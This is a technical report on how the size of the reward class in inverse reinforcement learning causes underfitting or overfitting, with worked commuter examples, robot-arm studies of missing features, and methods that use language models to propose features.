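# Overfitting and underfitting of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

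## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and what a hypothesis class is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, assuming that the agent pursues that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. An IRL method searches for the reward, but only within a set of candidates that somebody chose beforehand. If the set is too small to include a reward that accounts for the behaviour, the method underfits. If the set is too large for the data, the method may overfit by selecting a reward that accounts for accidents of the recordings.

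Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have developed closely related mathematics.

### The forward problem and the inverse one

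A commuter driving home from work is always in some *state* $s$, which consists of the stretch of road she is on and whether it is raining. Her *action* $a$ is her next turn. The *transition* probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. Her turn determines the next road, but the weather is random. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. Here most rewards are negative because she wants to spend less time driving. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and it can be 1 if the trip is sure to end. Her *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes each action in each state.

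Researchers call this arrangement, leaving out the policy, a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as the expected return over a horizon of $T$ steps,

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

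IRL infers the reward when the rest of this description is known. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of *demonstrations*, given the states, actions and transitions. Each demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the *expert*, the field's word for the observed agent, even if it has no special skill. In the commuter example, the observer has a road map and GPS traces of her trips, and wants to infer her preferences.

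Ng and Russell treated the case where the observer knows the expert's entire policy separately from the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Overfitting arises only in the second case, because a fully known policy has no sampling error. Ambiguity is a separate problem that affects both cases, since many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

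### Why anyone wants the reward

Behavioural cloning is simpler than inferring a reward. It fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions, as in any supervised learning problem. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Jordan Alexander quotes them in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Arora and Doshi explain why the reward is more transferable, an argument they credit to Stuart Russell. A slight change in the environment, such as in the noisiness of transitions, can make a copied policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, and a planner can compute new behaviour from it.

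The succinctness of rewards is also useful in practice. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a Google team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million training trips on a road graph with 200 million states. Each destination defines a slightly different decision problem, so with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a tabulated policy that covers every destination needs on the order of $S^2A$ numbers. A single tabulated reward serves all destinations and needs only on the order of $SA$. The team could therefore compute the reward of every edge in the graph once, store the results, and answer each user's request with a fast graph search.

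Economists, by contrast, infer preferences to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so historical data are of almost no use for predicting the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

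All these arguments assume that the inferred reward is correct or close to it, but a wrong reward transfers to a new environment just as easily.

### Reward classes of three sizes

The *reward class* $\mathcal{R}$, also called the hypothesis class, is the set of reward functions the method can choose from. Three kinds come up repeatedly in this report.

In a *linear* class the designer picks $d$ *features*, which are measured properties of a state or action such as minutes of travel, tolls or an unpaved surface. The reward is their weighted sum,

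$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a),$$

and the method fits only the weights $\theta$. If the commuter cares about something that no feature measures or stands in for, no choice of weights will express it.

A *neural network* combines the same kind of measurements nonlinearly, so it can represent a dislike of hills that applies only in the rain, even if the designer didn't foresee that interaction. Two roads with identical measurements still get identical rewards.

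A *table* has one free number for each state-action pair. In a finite environment, this class contains every reward of the form $r(s,a)$, including all the linear and neural ones. But nothing connects one entry to another. If the recordings suggest that the commuter avoids one narrow bridge in the wet, lowering the reward for crossing it does not lower the reward for crossing a similar bridge across town.

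The Google team fitted all three classes. Worldwide, the linear class had 3,900 parameters, the neural network 144,000, and the table 360 million, one for every edge of the graph (a road segment together with a permitted turn out of it). The table could account for facts that the features missed or got wrong. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a route as private property because of a gate that never closes, and the fitted table cancelled the mistake by putting a large positive reward on the gated segment. But each parameter in the table applies only to its own edge, so a table fitted in one region gives no information about rewards in another.

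The number of parameters is only a rough measure of a class's size. A table is also a linear class, with one feature per state-action pair that equals 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. A designer can also shrink a class by restricting its structure, for example by requiring the reward $r(s)$ to depend only on the state.

### The soft-optimal policy and how to fit it

A reward yields no predictions until a *behaviour model* links it to actions. Strict optimality is a brittle link, since one careless turn by the commuter could rule out every interesting reward. Most current methods assume instead that the expert follows a *soft-optimal policy*, which maximises the return plus an entropy bonus, a payment for spreading probability over several actions. Better actions are then more likely without being certain. For a reward $r$ the policy is

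$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where

$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_r(s'), \qquad V_r(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V_r(s)$ is a softened maximum of those values. On a trip of finite length, both also depend on the time step, and we compute them backwards from the end. Gleave and Toyer derive these equations with $\beta = 1$, while *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) keeps $\beta$ as the weight of the entropy bonus. Suppose two roads have values of −18 and −20. The driver takes the better road 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and only 60% of the time with $\beta = 5$, and the share approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero.

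The usual way to fit $\theta$ is maximum likelihood: choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. For $n$ demonstrations the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t).$$

A short calculation makes this more transparent. The logarithm of the policy is $(Q-V)/\beta$, and each $Q$ contains the $V$ of the following state. If transitions are deterministic, the $V$ terms cancel in pairs along the trajectory until only the first survives. For trips that start from the same state $s_0$, the objective becomes

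$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s^i_t,a^i_t) \;-\; V_\theta(s_0)\right].$$

This is the average return of the demonstrations minus the best soft return available under the same reward, so the fit favours rewards under which the demonstrations come close to that best return. For a linear class the gradient is $(\hat\mu - \mu_\theta)/\beta$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average discounted total of each feature in the demonstrations and $\mu_\theta$ is the expected total under the soft-optimal policy. The gradient is zero when the two are equal, which means the fitted driver spends, on average, as many minutes in traffic and as much on tolls as the real one. Maximizing likelihood therefore gives the same fit as matching expected feature totals.

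Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the equivalence is exact with unlimited data, and also on a finite sample when transitions are deterministic, as on a road map. With random transitions and a finite sample, chance variation in the transitions adds a correction term to the likelihood. The correction averages to zero, but it makes the likelihood problem nonconvex in general, while the feature-matching problem (which they state in a min-max form) stays convex for linear rewards. Gleave and Toyer consider it reasonable to drop the correction when the dataset is large. For a neural network, the gradient of the reward replaces the features. They note that feature matching then no longer justifies the method, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

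If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, any policy that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. This guarantee can fail if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features. Matching is much more demanding for a reward table, because its features are the individual state-action pairs and an unrestricted fit has to reproduce how often each pair occurs in the recordings. When there are few recordings, those frequencies are partly due to chance, and the fit reproduces the chance variation too.

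### Approximation error and estimation error

Write $D(r)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the one that $\pi_r$ produces. It is the average log-probability per trajectory that one loses by predicting with $\pi_r$ and not with the expert's true policy, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. For a fitted reward $\hat r$ the error splits in two:

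$$D(\hat r) \;=\; \underbrace{\inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D(r)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(\hat r) - \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D(r)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

*Approximation error* is the error of the best reward in the class, and it remains even with unlimited data. *Estimation error* is the additional error from choosing a reward using a finite sample. It shrinks with more demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the excess loss of the min-max fit, measured on the population of trajectories, equals $\beta$ times this estimation error, so the split between the two errors follows directly from what the method optimises.

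A problem is *well-specified* if some reward in the class, combined with the behaviour model, produces the expert's behaviour exactly, which makes the approximation error zero. Otherwise it is *misspecified*. A fit *underfits* when its total error is sizeable and mostly approximation error, and *overfits* when its total error is sizeable and mostly estimation error. Both depend on the amount of data, so a table that overfits ten trips may be adequate for ten million.

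Suppose the commuter makes one choice per trip, between a river road that takes 18 minutes and a motorway that takes 20, and that rain changes neither time. She takes the river road on 90% of dry days and 30% of wet ones, and half of all days are wet. A linear class with travel time as its only feature must predict the same probability of taking the river road in both weathers. Its best prediction is 60%, which leaves an approximation error of 0.205 (in natural-log units per trip). A table with an entry for each combination of weather and road has no approximation error.

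Suppose we now record five dry trips and five wet ones, and she takes the river road on four of the dry days and three of the wet ones. The travel-time class fits a probability of 70% for both conditions, with a total error of 0.228, nearly all of it approximation error. The table fits 80% for dry days and 60% for wet days, with a total error of 0.110, all of it estimation error. By the definitions above, the travel-time class underfits and the table overfits, but the table still has the lower total error. Knowing whether a class underfits or overfits therefore helps us decide which part of the error to reduce, but doesn't settle which class to prefer.

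A different sample of ten trips could reverse the ranking. In 59% of samples with five dry days, all five dry trips go by the river. Maximum likelihood on the table then drives the probability of the motorway on a dry day towards zero, and the error grows without bound because she does sometimes take it. This happens with the travel-time class only if all ten trips take the same route.

### What counts as success

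A small $D(\hat r)$ means that the fitted policy predicts the expert's behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. People who use IRL may instead want to recover the expert's reward itself, or want an agent that behaves well when it plans with the learned reward in a changed environment.

A method can achieve some of these goals without the others. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee transfer. However well the commuter's table predicted her old route, it has no entry for a bypass that the town opens later, while the cruder travel-time class at least yields a guess about it.

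Each goal also needs its own measure, and Arora and Doshi criticise the obvious ones. The numerical distance between the learned and true rewards is misleading because rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that differ at only a few state-action pairs can produce very different behaviour. The share of states where the learned and expert policies agree is also misleading, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi recommend the loss in value, which is the return of the expert's policy minus that of the learned policy, both under the true reward. Computing this loss requires knowing the true reward, so it is a measure for controlled experiments.

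Even for plain prediction, the choice of yardstick can change the ranking of classes. The Google team scored its rewards on held-out driving trips in nine metropolitan areas, with the same fitting method throughout:

| Reward class | Routes matched exactly | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Table | 49.3% | 26.75 |
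| Network plus table | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The table predicts the exact route more often than the linear class but has a much worse likelihood. An exact match depends only on which route ranks first, whereas misplaced confidence also worsens the likelihood. The table's size isn't enough reason to attribute its 26.75 to overfitting, because the network and table together form a still larger class and have the best likelihood of all. The overall scale of the rewards may be a better explanation, since a network can adjust it everywhere at once and a sparse table cannot.

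*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the clearest evidence that the best class depends on the goal. Its method repeatedly trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, derives a reward from the classifier, and improves the learner's policy using that reward. Fu, Luo and Levine tested it with rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ and with the smaller class $r(s)$.

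On standard imitation tasks, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, the larger class did better than the state-only class. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the larger class scored 1,840, the state-only class 892, and the expert 1,811. On a four-legged "ant", the larger class scored 1,239 and the state-only class 1,089.

The state-only class did better, however, when the goal was to recover the reward or use it in a different environment. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, it recovered the true reward up to a constant. The larger class returned a reward that depended on the training environment's transitions, and after Fu and colleagues changed those transitions, a policy planned from that reward was only marginally better than acting at random. In a maze whose wall they moved between training and testing, only their method with state-only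 rewards reached the goal consistently. When they disabled two of the ant's legs, the state-only reward led to a new crawling gait and a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the intact ant.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) makes a related argument for state-only rewards, on the grounds that an estimate of preferences over states is less sensitive to the dynamics behind the demonstrations and so better suited to predicting behaviour under different dynamics. The argument applies only if the expert's preferences are about states. In the 16-state environments, they were about states by construction. A commuter who hates turning left across traffic has a preference about actions, which a state-only class would leave out.

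## When the class is too small to contain the expert's reward

If the class leaves out a preference, such as the commuter's dislike of left turns, maximum likelihood still returns a reward. With enough demonstrations, that reward is the member of the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(r)$ from the expert's behaviour. The transition probabilities are the same under the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$, so they cancel, and the divergence becomes an average over the expert's distribution of trajectories, $P_E$:

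$$D(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)}\right].$$

Since $\pi_E$ does not depend on $r$, the reward with the smallest divergence also gives the expert's actions the highest expected log-probability. Maximum likelihood approximates this expectation with a sample average.

The minimiser $r^\star$ is the *best-in-class* reward. Its divergence $D(r^\star)$ is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. For linear classes, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, even if the class doesn't contain the expert's reward. In that case, recording more of a driver's trips only gives a more precise estimate of $r^\star$, which is not the driver's reward.

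The expectation in $D(r)$ is over the expert's trajectories, so $r^\star$ is the closest reward only for the situations in the data, weighted by how often they occur. It can be badly wrong in other situations.

### A driver who avoids a school

Suppose a driver's true reward is minus her travel time, minus 3 if the route passes a school. The designer didn't think of schools, so the class contains only rewards of the form $r = -w \times \text{time}$. The temperature $\beta$ is 1.

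In choice 1, road A takes 1 unit of time and passes the school, while road B takes 2 units and avoids it. Their true rewards are −4 and −2, so she takes B with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. Within the class, the log-odds of B over A are $-w$, so only $w = -2$ reproduces that probability. A negative $w$ gives longer journeys a higher reward.

The fitted reward matches her behaviour perfectly on this choice, and it would pass any test on held-out trips of the same kind. The problem counts as well-specified, because a reward in the class produces her behaviour exactly. In choice 2, road C takes 1 unit, road D takes 3, and neither passes a school. She takes C with probability 0.88, but the fitted reward predicts 0.02. A navigation system that planned with this reward would always send her down D, the longer road.

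Recording both choices exposes the conflict but can't resolve it, because no single $w$ suits both. The best compromise depends on how often each choice occurs:

| Recordings | Fitted $w$ | Predicted probability of B | Predicted probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 only | −2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Choice 1 twice as often as choice 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both equally often | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
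| Choice 2 only | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| *True behaviour* | | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With equal shares, the fit reproduces her average travel time of 1.56 units per trip, as feature matching requires. It does so by predicting too little travel time in choice 1 and too much in choice 2. The approximation error is 0.30 natural-log units per trip. The same driver can appear to love driving, be indifferent to it or dislike it, depending only on which trips are in the data. Even the last fit, which recovers her true weight on time, predicts choice 1 worse than the equal-shares fit does.

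The wrong sign in the first row has a simple source. In choice 1, taking B adds one unit of time and removes one school, so the two features move together in opposite directions. The fit has to explain her log-odds with time alone, which gives

$$w = 1 + 3\times\frac{\text{change in schools}}{\text{change in time}} = 1 + 3\times(-1) = -2.$$

The 1 is her true weight on time, and the −3 comes from the school. If the school were on the slower road, the same calculation would give $w = 4$, and she would appear to mind travel time four times as much as she does. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Leaving out a feature shifts the weights of the available features that correlate with it, so the weights in a small class can mislead even when the predictions are good.

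### Why a posterior distribution does not reveal the problem

Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one, but that distribution covers only the rewards in the class. If two weights $w$ and $w'$ have equal prior probability, then after $n$ trips the log posterior odds of $w$ against $w'$ average $n\,[D(w') - D(w)]$, where $D$ measures misfit to the expert's behavior. Any misfit that the two share cancels, so the posterior measures only how much better one wrong reward fits than another.

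When both choices are equally common, the divergence is 0.298 at $w = 0.31$ and 0.414 at the driver's true time weight of 1. After 100 trips, the odds favouring 0.31 over 1 are typically about 100,000 to 1. After 1,000 trips, a 95% credible interval for $w$ is roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The interval keeps narrowing around a reward that mispredicts both choices, so a safeguard that responds to a wide posterior would never switch on.

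### Checking whether any reward explains the behaviour

A single choice can show that the class is too small. Suppose travel time is the only feature and a person picks a 15-minute route when a 10-minute and a 20-minute route are also available. No value of $w$ makes her choice the single best one, because the shortest route is best when $w$ is positive and the longest is best when $w$ is negative.

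*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a test. In its model, a person gives a robot orders, and the robot estimates her reward weights from those orders and takes the best action under the estimate. The paper proves that a maximum-likelihood robot, with a suitable bound on the size of the weights, obeys the first order exactly when some reward in the class makes that order optimal. Disobeying the first order is therefore a warning that features are missing, and the robot can respond by deferring to the person.

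Milli and colleagues also found that leaving out relevant features does more harm than including irrelevant ones. A robot that lacks relevant features obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that follows every order. Irrelevant extra features make a robot obey more than it should, but it still does better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards the more complex model.

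The test is all-or-nothing, and people are noisy, so an odd choice may just be a slip. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimated by degrees how well any reward in the class accounts for a person's input. In reward notation, their model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

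$$P(\tau \mid \theta, c) \propto \exp\left(c\,\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)\right),$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ holds the trajectory's feature totals and $c \ge 0$ measures how consistently the person's behaviour follows the weights $\theta$. This $c$ is the inverse of the temperature $\beta$, though many robotics papers write it as $\beta$. Most methods fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with the weights, by updating a joint belief:

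$$b'(\theta,c) \propto P(\tau\mid\theta,c)\,b(\theta,c).$$

The length of $\theta$ is held at 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving $c$ would leave the predictions unchanged. If some $\theta$ explains the input, the belief concentrates on that $\theta$ and a high $c$. If none does, the belief moves to low values of $c$ for every $\theta$. At $c = 0$ all trajectories are equally likely for any weights, so the input leaves the belief about $\theta$ unchanged. Under Bayes' rule, the robot therefore learns less from input that no $\theta$ explains. A designer can also set a threshold for $c$ below which the robot stops to ask for clarification or ignores the input.

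In the school example, $\theta$ can only be a like or a dislike of travel time, and $c$ is the size of $w$. Fitting both choices gives $c = 0.31$, compared with 3.2 for a class that contains both features. The low value is a useful warning that a feature may be missing. Fitting choice 1 alone gives $c = 2$, which is little reason to suspect a problem. The method can detect a missing feature only if the data include situations where the available features are a poor substitute for it.

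### The robot-arm experiments

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to a table. The class had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table, and distance from the laptop. To make the calculation tractable, they used 19 weight vectors, nine values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories as the alternatives.

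When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. Two people came too close to the laptop, which lowered the best estimate of $c$ from 100 for a good single demonstration to about 1 for all 12 together, but the weights were still correct. When people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which depends on a feature outside the class, the belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $c$, as intended.

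The method failed when the starting position changed. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from such a path the method inferred, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. This is the same problem as in the driver's choice 1, with the laptop in place of travel time. Other people ignored the laptop, and their paths correctly led to low confidence. Pooling all 12 lowered the overall confidence, but the laptop explanation was still slightly favored.

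The method can also wrongly indicate that a feature is missing. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the optimal path under the feature's definition drops to the table at once and stays there. One such demonstration looked poorly explained even though the class contained the right feature, and it took all 12 demonstrations to identify the weights clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from a low $c$ whether a feature is missing or the behaviour model is wrong.

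They also adapted the method to physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Joint inference was too slow for this, so they estimated $c$ from the efficiency of the push:

$$\hat c = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^\star\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^\star$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose the class contains only distance from the table and someone twists the cup upright. The twist may also lower the cup slightly, but a much gentler push could have done that, so $\hat c$ is small. The robot then updates its weights by

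$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,p\,\left[\Phi(\tau_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\tau_{\text{planned}})\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $p$ is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set $p = 1$. To convert $\hat c$ into $p$, the researchers needed calibration data from pushes whose purpose they knew. They collected these from 12 more people and found that $\hat c$ was significantly higher when the class contained the feature that the person was correcting ($p$-value 0.0017).

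The final study compared this update with the $p = 1$ version, again with 12 participants. The arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and the relevant feature was in the class for half of the tasks. The new update led to significantly lower regret when the feature was absent ($p$-value 0.001) and practically the same regret when it was present ($p$-value 0.999). Regret was the gap in feature totals between the robot's path and the desired one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new update ($p$-value 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

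Those ratings make sense, because the update protects the weights on known features but doesn't teach the robot about the cup's angle. The evidence is also limited to small groups, one kind of task and a handful of features. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to become harder as classes grow, since a rich class nearly always contains some reward that explains a single input. Only a large and varied set of inputs can then rule out every wrong reward.

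### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot has a sign that something is missing, an obvious response is to switch to a much larger class, such as a neural network over the raw state, and ask for more demonstrations. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) compared this with asking the person to teach the missing feature directly. In the paper's method, a low $\hat c$ triggers a request for *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable.

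The feature's value should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of states in it is a training example of which should score higher. An average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which gave 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs, and the robot then returns to the original correction to learn the feature's weight. A demonstration contains less information about the feature than a trace does, because it reflects all of the person's preferences at once and rarely visits states they want to avoid.

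The researchers tested both approaches on a real robot arm with a 27-dimensional state, in three tasks that each had one feature missing. The comparison method fitted a neural-network reward to demonstrations and also had access to the known features. Its demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states. The rewards built from feature traces were still closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Their error fell steadily with more traces, while the network's error did not and varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues think the network probably overfitted.

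People had to give about ten traces to teach each feature. In a simulated version, 12 people gave ten traces for each of three features, and the results were far closer to those from expert traces than to those from an untrained network. Rewards built on the participants' features still beat the neural-network reward, even though the neural network had expert demonstrations from the physical robot. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who feels only that the robot's motion is uncomfortable may not know what to demonstrate. The researchers also had to restrict the feature network's inputs to either positions or orientations, because spurious correlations made training on both difficult, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of the missing feature.

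A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), allows the initial feature set to be empty, so people can teach all the features.

### Features proposed by language models

A language model can reduce this effort by guessing the missing feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, which starts from an incomplete feature set and fits a reward by ordinary IRL. It then gives a language model two trajectories, the person's demonstration and the best one under the current reward, and asks which feature explains the difference. The model names one feature and writes code to compute it. ALGAE refits the weights and repeats the process until the two trajectories are close enough.

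Peng and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour on a scale from 0, the worst trajectory under the true reward, to 1, the best. After they moved the relevant object to a new place, ALGAE scored 1.00 in three grid worlds. On a simulated arm it scored 0.93 for avoiding a laptop, 0.67 for keeping a cup upright, 0.65 for staying near a table and 0.53 for avoiding a person. A reward fitted to the raw state scored between 0.31 and 0.62 across the seven tasks, about the same as randomly picked trajectories. Asking the language model for all the features at once, without the contrasting trajectories, led to scores between 0.45 and 0.90, partly because the model proposed many irrelevant features. ALGAE had no clear advantage over this prompting method for avoiding a person.

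On a real four-legged robot, ALGAE needed only three demonstrations per task, and nobody had to teach it a feature. However, in the simulated experiments its stopping rule compared trajectories on the true features, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. In practice, a person would have to watch the robot after each round and judge whether its behaviour was right.

Having a feature on the list doesn't guarantee that the demonstrations contain information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy to attend to it, so her weight on that feature is unclear. Their method identifies features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names those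 features to her and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a physical arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random requests or passive data collection.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the same kind of detection and studies how the robot should resolve the uncertainty with targeted questions about preferences. Both methods assume a list of candidate features. A school that isn't on the list has no measured variation, so a robot using either method wouldn't ask about it.

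*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses typed corrections to change the list of features. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, the method, FLEX, can add distance from the laptop as a feature. It can also broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl. A language model makes each of these decisions in turn, and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

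The grid-world experiments compared FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds features, with a method that only removes features from an exhaustive list, and with a single prompt that asks the language model to rewrite the whole set. Scores are on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Edits that the correction calls for | ALGAE (add only) | Remove only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
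| Broaden | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and broaden | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and broaden | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's own three operations, which partly explains its lead. ALGAE's poor results on scenarios that require more than adding a feature are more informative. Both methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and newer models might well do better with a single prompt.

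FLEX requires little effort from its users. In a study with 12 people, each participant typed five corrections for each of three tasks, using a different method for each task, in a one-hour session that included a tutorial. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Providing demonstrations takes additional effort, and experts supplied them for the test on physical-robot data. Participants saw the desired trajectory and worked towards a preference that the researchers had set, so the study didn't test whether people can identify and describe their own preferences.

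Language models are most useful here when the missing preference is common, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that their common-sense guesses fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also can't make full use of a request to stay *even further* from the laptop, because it uses language only to choose features and learns their weights from the demonstrations.

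Adding features can also lead to overfitting over a longer series of corrections. In simulated sequences of five corrections, FLEX reached the intended reward after one or two and stayed close to it as the objects on the table changed. The other methods' scores fell with further corrections because their feature sets accumulated irrelevant features and the fitted rewards became too specific to the latest scene.

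## When the class is large enough to fit the noise

Each feature added to a reward lets it fit the recorded behaviour more closely, including the part due to chance. A reward table can fit all of the recorded behaviour, and inferring a reward then gives the same predictions as counting how often the expert took each action. Those predictions are only as reliable as the counts.

### How an unrestricted class copies the sample

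Take any policy $p$ that gives every action some probability, and define a reward from it:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log p(a\mid s).$$

On the last step of a trip there is no future to consider, so $Q$ equals the reward and

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{\beta\log p(a\mid s)}{\beta}\right) = \beta\log\sum_a p(a\mid s) = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

One step earlier, every possible next state has value zero, so $Q$ is again $\beta\log p$ and $V$ is again zero. The same calculation applies at every earlier step. The soft-optimal policy is $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$, which equals $p$.

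Every such policy is therefore soft-optimal for some table, so finding the most likely reward among all tables amounts to finding the most likely policy among all policies. If the expert was in state $s$ on $n(s)$ occasions and took action $a$ on $n(s,a)$ of them, the log-likelihood without discounting is the sum of $n(s,a)\log p(a\mid s)$, which is highest at $\hat p(a\mid s) = n(s,a)/n(s)$. The fitted policy reproduces the observed action frequencies in each state, much as Ho and Ermon (2016) found that IRL with no penalty on the reward matches the expert's visit frequencies exactly.

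Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version for any class of policies $\mathcal{P}$ with bounded log-probabilities. They pair each policy $p$ in the class with the reward $\beta\log p$. The min-max form of IRL over those rewards then has the same loss as behavioural cloning over $\mathcal{P}$, up to the factor $\beta$, so the best reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the best policy. This holds on a finite sample even when transitions are random, because the value of every next state is zero and the usual correction term therefore vanishes.

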